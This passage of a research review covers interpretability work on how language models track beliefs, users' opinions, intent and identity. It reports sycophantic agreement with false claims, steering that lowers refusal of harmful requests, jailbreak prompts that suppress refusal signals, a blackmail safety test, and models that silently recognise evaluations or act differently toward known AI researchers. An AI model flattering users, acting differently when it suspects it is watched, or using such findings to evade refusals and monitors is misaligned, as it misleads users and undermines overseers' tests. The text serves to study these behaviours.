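If the question asks what Bob believes about the cup, no drink carries both Bob's tag and the cup's. The model then answers "unknown".

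### Testing the lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by activation patching, using 80 pairs of stories per experiment. They call these tests interchange interventions. A test succeeds if the model's answer changes to the one their proposed algorithm predicts.

In the most informative test, the researchers copied the final token's activations from one story into another. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". When the researchers copied activations from the tea story into the original after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations already contained the word. When they did so between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently became "beer", which is wrong for both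 stories. At those layers, the activations must have carried the tag "first drink" rather than the word "tea".

To test the binding, the researchers took a story with the same characters and drinks but the two sentences in reverse order. They used its activations to give "beer" the second set of tags and "coffee" the first, without changing either word. This swap changed the answer about Carla's cup from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

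They also changed the tags at the character and object tokens. Doing this in layers 20 to 34 flipped the model's answer, but only when they held the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise, the change reached the copies of the tags at both the drinks and the question, so the tags still matched and the model usually gave its original answer, as the algorithm predicts.

### What one character sees another do

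Another set of stories includes the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, so the correct answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee." Prakash and colleagues propose that the model tags the relation between the two characters and uses the tag in another lookback.

Researchers took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and patched in activations from one in which he could. Patching the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because the tags at the two places have to match.

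The information this lookback retrieves is less certain. Blocking attention between the relevant sentences suggested that the lookback retrieves Carla's tag, which would let a question about Bob lead to the drink bound to Carla. But with only two characters, the researchers couldn't rule out alternatives.

### How far the lookback account extends

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three answered at least 88% of questions correctly both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model often used to study representations of users, answered 72% correctly without them and 31% with them. The experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly, so they explain how these models succeed on such stories, but not why these or smaller models fail.

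With three characters, all three models could still answer when no character saw another, and Qwen used the same lookbacks. None of the models could consistently answer when the text included sentences about who could see whom.

The main stories also contain no false beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows the contents or doesn't. The model could answer the simplest questions by looking up what each character did, without representing any beliefs. The Noor stories do contain false beliefs, and patching gave preliminary evidence that Llama-3-70B uses similar lookbacks there. But the tags occupied different parts of the activation space, so a direction learned from one set of stories may not work on the other.

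### General machinery for beliefs and other records

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions, the "slot", that holds a colour, and another set, the "router", that selects whether a question is about Anna's belief or reality. The slot has no marker for belief. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief had 89% to 95% of their effect on answers about reality. Changing the router switched the answer between the two colours in the text.

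The results held for 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. They suggest that a probe could detect "blue" in the activations without showing whether the model treats blue as Anna's opinion or as a fact. The distinction between opinion and fact appears when the model processes the question.

Bob's beliefs have to be inferred from what he saw, but users often state theirs. Steele and colleagues compared the two kinds of belief in base models, which have had no chat training. Directions trained on one kind also controlled the other, at 74% to 97% of their full strength. This makes it more plausible that findings about Bob also apply to a user who says "I think the cup is blue", although the experiments involved only third parties.

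The mechanism that language models use to track beliefs may not be specific to minds. A photograph of Noor's pitcher taken before the swap would also show the wrong milk. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that directions learned from photographs and the states of computer programs shifted answers about beliefs 75% to 111% as much as directions learned from beliefs did. The study found no separate mechanism for beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, does identify "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models and links them to questions that require separating facts learned in pretraining from beliefs assigned to someone. However, these heads could also matter for questions about photographs.

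A concept of a person could use this general machinery, as it might use general machinery for colours or places. Finding the machinery is therefore not enough to show that a model has a concept of a person.

### When the user states an opinion

In a conversation, the model also has to respond to the person who holds the belief. It may agree with or flatter that person too much, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, suppose a user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for the answer. A model that normally answers 6 but now answers 5 is deferring to the user.

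Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim even though the model answers correctly when asked a neutral question. Genuine agreement means repeating a user's true claim. Sycophantic praise means telling users they are brilliant, whether or not they are right. Using arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, the researchers took the average difference in activations between examples with and without each behaviour.

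In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in all layers.

The divergence between the two kinds of agreement is hard to interpret because they are defined to differ only in whether the claim is true. The middle layers might represent whether the claim is true without representing deference to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty is an open question.

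They then steered three models along each direction. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The second is the largest average change in either of the other behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
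| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that praise and the two kinds of agreement are causally separable. This is well supported for praise, because steering the Qwen models towards it had almost no effect on either kind of agreement.

The test is much weaker for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models accepted essentially all true claims and almost no false ones. The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement, but genuine agreement was already at its maximum and couldn't increase. They also steered away from genuine agreement, but sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could hardly fall. A single direction for agreeing with the user would therefore have produced much the same results.

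A harder test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the question of what lies beneath Denver Airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement, and steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as sycophantic agreement. These results are better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are partly separate.

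In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption over five turns, steering Qwen towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. The two kinds of steering increased the number of times Qwen changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that several forms of sycophancy look alike in a model's answers but are easy to distinguish in its activations. Probes identified the form with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But different prompts induced the different forms, so the probes may have detected the kind of pressure in the prompt instead of how the model responded to it.

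Models can also be sycophantic when they judge a user's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work. A model could write such praise without representing the user's beliefs or ability.

### Separating the user's opinion from the urge to agree

Directions for agreement and praise describe how the assistant responds, so they belong to what Viégas and Wattenberg call the System Model. They don't show where the model represents the user's opinion. A model could represent that opinion accurately and still disagree with it, or it could repeat the user's number only because it appeared in the prompt.

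Researchers could use two questions to test whether steering towards sycophantic agreement affects only the model's willingness to agree. After the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, they could ask "What is 18 − 12?" in one run and "What do I think 18 − 12 is?" in another. If steering affects only willingness to agree, it should change the first answer from 6 to 5 and leave the second at 5. If the second answer also changed, steering would be affecting something else as well.

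Researchers could then use a method like that of Steele and colleagues to replace 5 with 7 in the represented opinion, without changing the text. If the model then reported that the user thinks the answer is 7, the edit would have changed its representation of the user's opinion. If the model also answered 7 to the arithmetic question when steered towards agreement, its sycophancy would depend on that representation. If it still answered 5, it would probably be copying the number from the prompt without using that representation.

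### What the user doesn't know

Users seldom say what they don't know, so their knowledge is harder to study than their opinions. The education probes of Chen and colleagues provide a rough proxy, but education is a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular subject. For example, an electrician who left school at 16 will usually know more about fuse boxes than a historian with a doctorate.

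A probe for a user's expertise might detect only technical terms, much as probes for gender and age might detect only wording. To build a better dataset, researchers could test people's knowledge directly and then record experts and beginners asking about the same problems. The dataset should include beginners who paste in an expert's email and experts who write casually. Asking a model to explain the same problem to each of them would show whether its answers depend on the person's knowledge or just on the language in the prompt.

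Knowledge also depends on what someone has had the chance to see. If an assistant opens a file that its user hasn't read, it needs to explain facts that it could take for granted if the user had read the file. The user is like Bob, who didn't see Carla fill the cup.

### From story characters to the user

The detailed causal evidence about belief tracking comes from story characters and might not carry over to users. Prakash and colleagues found that the model used different parts of its activation space even for two sets of stories. A user also takes part in the conversation, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations depend on who is speaking. The prompts in the lookback experiments also included instructions to track beliefs, whereas an ordinary user just asks for help.

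Researchers could test whether a model tracks the user's own beliefs by rewriting the same stories in the first person. The user would say, "I filled the bottle with beer, and Carla filled the cup while I was out of the room." The assistant would learn from another source, such as a file, that the cup contains coffee. If the user then asked, "What do I think is in the cup?", the right answer would be that the user doesn't know.

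The next step would be to patch activations between the two formats. If the model still retrieved the drink bound to the user after the tag for Bob in the original story replaced the tag for "I" in the conversation, it would be using the same lookup in both formats. The experiment would also need a control in which the user tells a story about Bob, since the model might treat "I" as just another character's name.

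Finally, the user could make an ordinary request, such as "Help me label these drinks for the customers." A model that uses its record of what the user has seen should mention that the cup contains coffee but shouldn't need to explain what is in the bottle. Switching the visibility information in the activations should change which drinks the model explains, even though the request stays the same.

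## Perceived intent and goals of the user

Even if an assistant tracked everything its user had seen, it might not be able to infer why the user is asking. Users' goals are hard to study because the same request can serve different goals, and users seldom state theirs.

### One question, two purposes

In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. A model might represent four things about this user, only some of which differ between the two cases.

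| | Someone planning a show | Someone building explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | Ignition energy of fireworks | Ignition energy of fireworks |
| Immediate task | Give a figure | Give a figure |
| Purpose | Choose suitable equipment | Set off a bomb |
| Longer-term aims | Start a business running displays | Take revenge on a former employer |

A model that refuses a question about explosives may be reacting to the subject without estimating anything about the user. To find a representation of the user's purpose, researchers have to vary the evidence about that purpose while keeping the content and the task the same.

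Safety training encourages models to estimate what users intend. OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). This rewards models for sorting intent into only two categories. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training based on whether the answer is safe, so perceived intent may have less influence on refusals in newer models.

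Models can also get the user's purpose wrong. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a factual question about Parkinson's disease when it had no information about the user. When the user was a retiree, the model treated the question as a request for medical advice and refused to answer.

### Perceived intent and refusal

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found early evidence, in *Who's asking?*, that a model's refusals depend on how it perceives the user. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards treating its user as altruistic or selfish while it responded to harmful requests. The model was more likely to answer a user it treated as altruistic, and steering the perceived user had more effect than steering refusal directly. Claiming good character in the prompt was much less effective, and of the four favourable traits they tried there, only curiosity significantly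 increased the share of requests the model answered.

The team also had the model describe the steered activations in words. When they steered away from selfishness, the model gave innocent motives for the requests. For example, it explained a question about making a loud noise with household items as a relaxing do-it-yourself project. This explanation changes the content of the request as well as its purpose, so the steering may have made the request itself seem harmless.

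Holmov and colleagues studied perceived intent more directly, using the compressed user vector they had trained to reproduce a model's beliefs about its user. They measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's user vectors pointed towards "benign" rather than "adversarial" on 390 questions from a collection that chatbots are supposed to refuse. This single number predicted the model's refusals with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused question scores as more adversarial than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance.

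The prediction alone can't show that the model judges the person. The questions differ in content, so a model that reacted only to dangerous subjects could produce the same result. A classifier might do well using only the wording of the questions, but Holmov and colleagues did not report that baseline.

Related probes have turned out to rely heavily on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, in one case using the same collection of forbidden questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, that probe scored 99.4% on held-out prompts from the same sources but recognised only 7.5% and 15.2% of the malicious prompts in two other collections. The team then replaced harmful content with harmless content, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe trained on one of the two other collections recognised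 only 21% of that collection's altered prompts as harmless, but 96% after the team also rephrased them.

The result from Holmov and colleagues is less open to this objection. They learned the direction from the model's answers about other conversations, and it still predicted refusals on the forbidden questions. They also tested whether it could tell refused questions from answered ones within a single collection, so differences between collections couldn't help.

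Their stronger evidence comes from editing the perceived intent while leaving the request unchanged. On a set of harmful requests, shifting the user towards "benign" lowered Llama's refusal rate from 98% to 62%. The answers also became more specific, which suggests that the edit didn't just turn refusals into nonsense. However, editing the user's perceived gender lowered the rate to 87%, as did random edits of the same size, on average. About 11 of the 36 percentage points could come from disturbing the network in any direction, which leaves about 25 that depend on the direction of the edit. The team ran these refusal experiments on only one model, with three random directions.

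Llama still refused most of the requests after the edit, so perceived intent is one of several influences on refusal. For example, the model might refuse to explain bomb-making even when it represents the user as merely curious.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The edit might have changed the model's judgement of the user, its judgement of the request or just its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the last two are distinct. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the reply, after the markers that chat software adds.

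Models refuse most harmful instructions, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token before the reply, they resembled those for other accepted instructions. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus reflected harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the coming response just before the reply. In their slides, the researchers report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two resulting directions in Llama 2.

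Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal left it at "No".

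The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. In the slides, steering towards refusal changes the answer to "No" even for a request about making a bomb, so the steered answer is a poor guide to the model's judgement. When a reader raised a similar concern, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may make the model produce words of refusal without representing a decision to decline.

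Some prompts written to bypass safeguards lowered the model's refusal signal but left much of its harmfulness signal in place, so a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal can catch harmful requests that the model would accept. On prompts that used persuasion, such a monitor on Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

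The harmfulness of a request is separate from the intent of the user who makes it. If someone who wants to clean a bathroom asks how much bleach to mix with ammonia, an answer could cause serious harm although the user intends none. If someone who has threatened a neighbour asks for a bread recipe, the user may be malicious but the recipe is harmless. To test whether a model separates the two, researchers could steer it along its directions for harmfulness and perceived intent, and ask it about each user, "Could this request cause harm?" and "Does this user mean harm?" Steering perceived intent should change only the second answer. If it also changed the first, the steering would be affecting a broader judgement of danger.

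Published comparisons don't settle whether steering a model's perception of its user is largely steering refusal. In Llama 2, the directions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues built for a selfish user and for refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.88. Some of that similarity probably comes from their shared format, because both directions were built from yes-or-no questions, and vectors trained towards "yes" tended to resemble one another whatever they were about.

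### Four directions that nearly coincide

In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the direction from adversarial to benign intent was close to three others: from sceptical to trusting of AI, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. The average cosine similarity was 0.91.

One explanation is that the models estimate the user's purpose and use the user's manner as evidence. People who try to make a chatbot misbehave may also insult it or challenge its answers, so an estimate of bad intent would rise with signs of hostility or distrust. The directions could then be close even if the models represented purpose separately from manner.

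Alternatively, the models may have a single axis of suspicion or unpleasantness that all four multiple-choice questions measure. General findings about word meanings make this plausible. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and compared them with human ratings of 360 words. In both the models and the human ratings, the main dimension ran from good to bad. Steering a word along one direction also shifted the model's ratings on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" would also make it "softer". Similarly, a user who seemed more pleasant might also seem more honest and more trusting.

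The wording of the intent questions adds to the problem, because some versions replaced "adversarial" with "abusive", which could describe an angry customer as well as someone planning a crime. The models' answers about intent were more consistent across wordings than those about any other attribute, with 92% to 95% agreement. This shows that the judgement is stable, but doesn't establish that the models are judging the user's purpose.

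The mix of adversarial prompts and ordinary chats in the training conversations may also have made the directions look more alike. Let $p_1$ be the share of adversarial prompts among conversations with one value of an attribute, such as "hostile", and $p_2$ the share among those with the opposite value. The direction between the two averages is

$$d = (p_2 - p_1)(\mu_{\text{adv}} - \mu_{\text{chat}}) + w$$

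where $\mu_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mu_{\text{chat}}$ are the average user vectors for the two collections, and $w$ is the difference between the two values within the collections. If the models also answered "sceptical", "low tolerance" and "hostile" more often for adversarial prompts, the first term would point the same way for all four attributes. A large gap between the collections could then produce a cosine near 0.91 even if the four values of $w$ were quite different. Computing the directions within each collection would remove this effect.

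Users whose manner conflicts with their purpose would separate the two explanations more directly.

| User | If the model judges purpose | If it has one axis of suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Polite fraudster who praises the assistant | Adversarial | Benign |
| Angry customer who wants a refund | Benign | Adversarial |
| Nurse who doubts the model's answer about a dose | Benign | Adversarial |

These conversations would have to show the user's purpose through context, because an explicit statement of it, such as a user saying they plan to commit fraud, would give the answer away. A second experiment could remove everything the intent direction shares with the other three directions, then edit the model with what remains. If this edit still changed refusals more than a random edit did, the model would be using something specific to intent.

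The existing refusal experiment can't test this distinction. Holmov and colleagues used intent to stand for the whole group of directions and did not report how editing trust or error tolerance affects refusals. Because the directions are so close, those edits might work almost as well as editing intent. Editing gender is a useful control for the effect of editing any belief about the user, but it doesn't show that intent matters more than friendliness.

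Models seem to make fine distinctions between kinds of harmful content. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise finds that types of harm share a structured space instead of a single direction. A model could therefore represent the kind of harm a request might cause but have only a crude estimate of whether the user intends it.

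### Telling what a benign user wants

Even if a model really judges whether a user's intent is good or bad, that judgement captures little of what the user wants. It would put someone planning a firework show, a novelist researching a scene and a child curious about rockets in the same category, although each needs a different answer.

Few studies have looked inside models for representations of users' benign goals. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is the closest match. Kwon knew of no earlier work that treated the goal of a message's sender as a linear feature with causal effects. In the experiment, a user shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of the message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but the sentence before them expresses pride in one version and asks for the flaws in the other.

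Kwon trained probes on activations from just before the reply, using seven of eight pairs of phrasings, and tested them on the eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier that counted words scored 0.48, about chance. Probes also reached 1.00 on five other models and 0.99 on two base models. This is a much larger gain over word counts than in the studies of demographic attributes. However, a classifier that compared the meanings of whole sentences would be a harder baseline to beat, because the sentence before the reply states what the user wants.

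In a harder version, the user only implied the purpose, for example by saying the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into their portfolio. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon wrote more messages that varied warmth and purpose separately. In the two models tested, the directions for warmth and purpose were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.16. Probes trained on warm messages scored 0.83 on neutral ones in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B (chance is 0.5), so the probe detects more than warmth at least in Qwen.

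The models didn't always act on the user's purpose. When users wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B avoided unsolicited feedback in only 65% of its replies. The probe classified the purpose correctly in all of these conversations, including those where the model offered feedback, so it wasn't simply detecting the planned reply. Two other models behaved similarly, while the remaining three avoided feedback at least 82% of the time. Telling Qwen to consider what the person was looking for lowered its rate of avoiding feedback to 45%.

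Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards "wants recognition" raised the rate from 65% to 98%. But the same kind of steering also reduced criticism for users who had explicitly asked for it. The share of these users who received any fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering might have made the models misjudge what these users wanted, or it might have suppressed feedback regardless of the purpose the models inferred.

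Kwon favours the first explanation because the purpose direction was nearly at right angles to a direction for offering feedback, but the estimate of the feedback direction was noisy. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards "wants criticism" instead of "wants recognition" also led to feedback in 14 more of 24 replies, only slightly above the difference of 13 made by the most effective of 48 random directions. Asking the steered model what the user hoped to hear would test the explanation more directly.

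Kwon found weaker results for a second distinction, between users who wanted someone to listen to a problem and users who wanted a solution. The purpose was again implied rather than stated. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, against 0.57 for word counts, but steering changed the replies no more reliably than random directions did. The models therefore encode some information about this purpose, but the experiment doesn't show that they use it.

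### Preferences, hidden goals and agents

Three other recent papers study related questions but don't establish how models represent what users want. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons that signal that a question is underspecified. Such a signal could prompt a model to ask for clarification, but it doesn't represent what the user left out. *FleetPilot* (2026) builds steering vectors from a user's history to personalise answers, but cautions that these vectors may not isolate the user's preferences. A history full of short emails, for example, might reflect the user's job more than their taste. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether models can identify a person's hidden goals, including after asking questions, but it examines only the models' answers.

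Research on agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, has found representations of the agent's own goals rather than the user's. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the next move of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The next move would be the same whether the user wanted to reach the destination or just to test the agent, so predicting it doesn't show that the model represents the user's goal.

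In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model a list of two to four operations to program, such as checking for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads that encode the next operation. The same model could describe the operation correctly at least 90% of the time when given these heads' output from three tokens before it began writing the code. Inserting this output while the model was writing a program in another language usually made it write the same operation.

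The model follows its goal by repeatedly rereading the instructions. When researchers changed what 250 attention heads read in the list of operations, the model switched to the operation from the other list in about 94% of cases. The model could reread its goal because the prompt spelled out every operation. When a purpose is unstated, the model has no such text to reread, so it would have to infer the purpose again at each step or retrieve an earlier inference stored in the conversation's activations. Nobody has yet shown whether the model does either.

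A coding request could test whether a model uses what it knows about the user's purpose. Suppose a teacher mentions preparing an exercise, an engineer in another conversation mentions processing millions of files, and both then ask for a palindrome checker in the same words. A model that uses the purpose should write readable code for the teacher and fast code for the engineer. Patching activations from one conversation into the other could then show where in the model the purpose affects the code.

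*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a general standard for such tests. If $\pi(p)$ is the distribution of a model's responses to prompt $p$, and $I(p)$ is the intent behind the prompt, the model understands intent when, for every pair of prompts,

$$\pi(p_i) = \pi(p_j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad I(p_i) = I(p_j)$$

A model should respond similarly to different wordings of the same intent and differently to different intents. The study acknowledges that this standard may be too strict. For example, a child and an engineer might both want to know how a firework works but need different explanations. The standard is also an incomplete test of internal representations, because a model could meet it by responding to cues in the text without representing the user's purpose.

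Longer-term aims would be even harder to find, because they can conflict with the immediate task. A student who asks for the solution to a problem may want to finish tonight's homework and also pass an exam in June. The full solution serves the first aim, but a hint may serve the second better. None of these experiments varied a longer-term aim while keeping the request and its immediate purpose the same. An experiment that did so would need to follow the student over several requests, because a model that represented passing the exam as the student's aim should use that aim when helping with a study timetable and a practice quiz as well as the homework.

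## Recognising particular people, evaluators and graders

The research covered so far is about kinds of users, such as women, frightened people or novelists. A model may also recognise one particular person, or it may infer that nobody needs the answer because the message comes from a researcher testing the model or from a training exercise that a program will score.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) studied how models recognise individual users. Assistants often have access to a user's identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, includes a logged-in user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. An assistant working on someone's computer can also find names in files and settings, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. The experiments supplied an e-mail address, a folder named after the user and a short memory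 file giving the user's name and profession, but didn't use writing style.

The team compared 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. The invented colleagues help separate the effect of a name from the effect of an employer. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people, although some of its answers expressed doubt that the user was really that person.

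Each identity then went through the same four tasks, with about 100 items per task. In one, Claude decides whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the approved list, and states how confident it is that it would really act that way. In the others, it estimates its chance of solving very hard exam questions, grades an answer from 1 to 10, or responds to a request that might be harmful. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three.

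### Lower confidence and harsher grades

With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 points when asked about its confidence and 10 points on the borderline requests. It refused about as often as usual. The invented colleagues shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less.

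The effects behind these averages varied widely between people. The biggest overall shift was for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points, the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points, and the share of her borderline requests it treated with suspicion fell by 7.3 points. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results are not evidence about the people themselves, and they think the effects are almost certainly an unintended result of training.

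The drop in confidence for Askell is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users, because Claude's confidence varies so little among them (a standard deviation of about 0.6 points). The effect is very unlikely to be noise, but it is too small to notice in a single answer.

Suspicion of Askell's requests fell by 11 points when the team used an e-mail address she had published, and by 3.3 points when they constructed one from her employer's name. Some of this gap may be chance, because there were only about 100 requests per address. If the gap is real, Claude was responding partly to the familiar address itself, since the name and employer were the same both times.

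In 22 of 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered confidence, and the drop was significant in 16. It lowered grades in 21 or 22, depending on the format, and no model showed a significant shift the other way. But other people may have more effect on other models. When the team ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, caused the largest shift, and Askell came 45th. The second largest came from an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GLM-5.2 couldn't have known that person's work, so the employer, perhaps in combination with the name, must have been enough to cause the shift.

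### What the models say about it

Claude almost never mentioned any of this. In 14,066 trials, a judge model found 118 (0.84%) in which the reasoning referred to the user's identity and 213 (1.5%) in which it raised the possibility of a test. The judge saw only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may omit some mentions. Older models referred to the user's identity more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning and GLM-4.6 in 64%, compared with under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is a recent exception.

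The effect of well-known people in AI doesn't depend much on written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, they still lowered Sonnet 5's confidence by 80% to 83% as much as with it on. Reasoning mattered more for invented AI company employees whose work was described as testing models for misaligned behaviour. They lowered confidence by 3.82 points with reasoning and 1.70 without it, and for some of these identities Claude's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 48% of responses. The job description seems to lower confidence largely through the model's written reasoning.

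All of this evidence is behavioural. Claude may represent Askell as the person asking, or her name may make a test of its character seem more likely. Her name may instead simply bring in associations from texts about how uncertain Claude should be about itself, which would lower its stated confidence without any user model.

### Tests that a model recognises but does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it had inferred a tester. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English and sometimes invent details. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a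 constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly observe whether the model took the scenario for a test, so the researchers made a test seem more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

1. **Evaluations and real use.** The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. As a control, the researchers examined 50 real Claude Code transcripts, and the NLA flagged two.
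2. **Steering.** They built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model is undergoing testing and a matched prompt without that statement. Adding it raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
3. **Realistic wording.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings stayed level or fell in all 11, though some of the differences were within noise.

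Each result has another possible explanation. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to evaluation as a topic. Steering adds the idea of testing directly, and an NLA's output might mention it regardless of its role in the network. Rewriting a question removes its exam format, which a network could detect without estimating who will read the answer. Together, the three results are good evidence that the activations register signs of a test, but weaker evidence that the network represents a tester, meaning someone with a purpose who will judge the reply.

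The readings also miss some cases of evaluation awareness. On the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but the NLA's descriptions of nearby tokens didn't mention one. Anthropic compared NLAs, probes and a direct follow-up question as measures of evaluation awareness in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The three measures agreed only weakly, although all of them gave higher readings for scenarios that looked more suspicious.

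### A person in distress or a test case

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a conversation in which the user is easy to confuse with whoever is judging the answer. A simulated user asked a credit union's assistant to add a beneficiary to an account, then hinted at thoughts of suicide. In its written reasoning, the model treated the user as someone who might be in danger, and it offered crisis resources. The NLA's descriptions referred to an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". The model could have written the same reply out of concern for the user or for its score.

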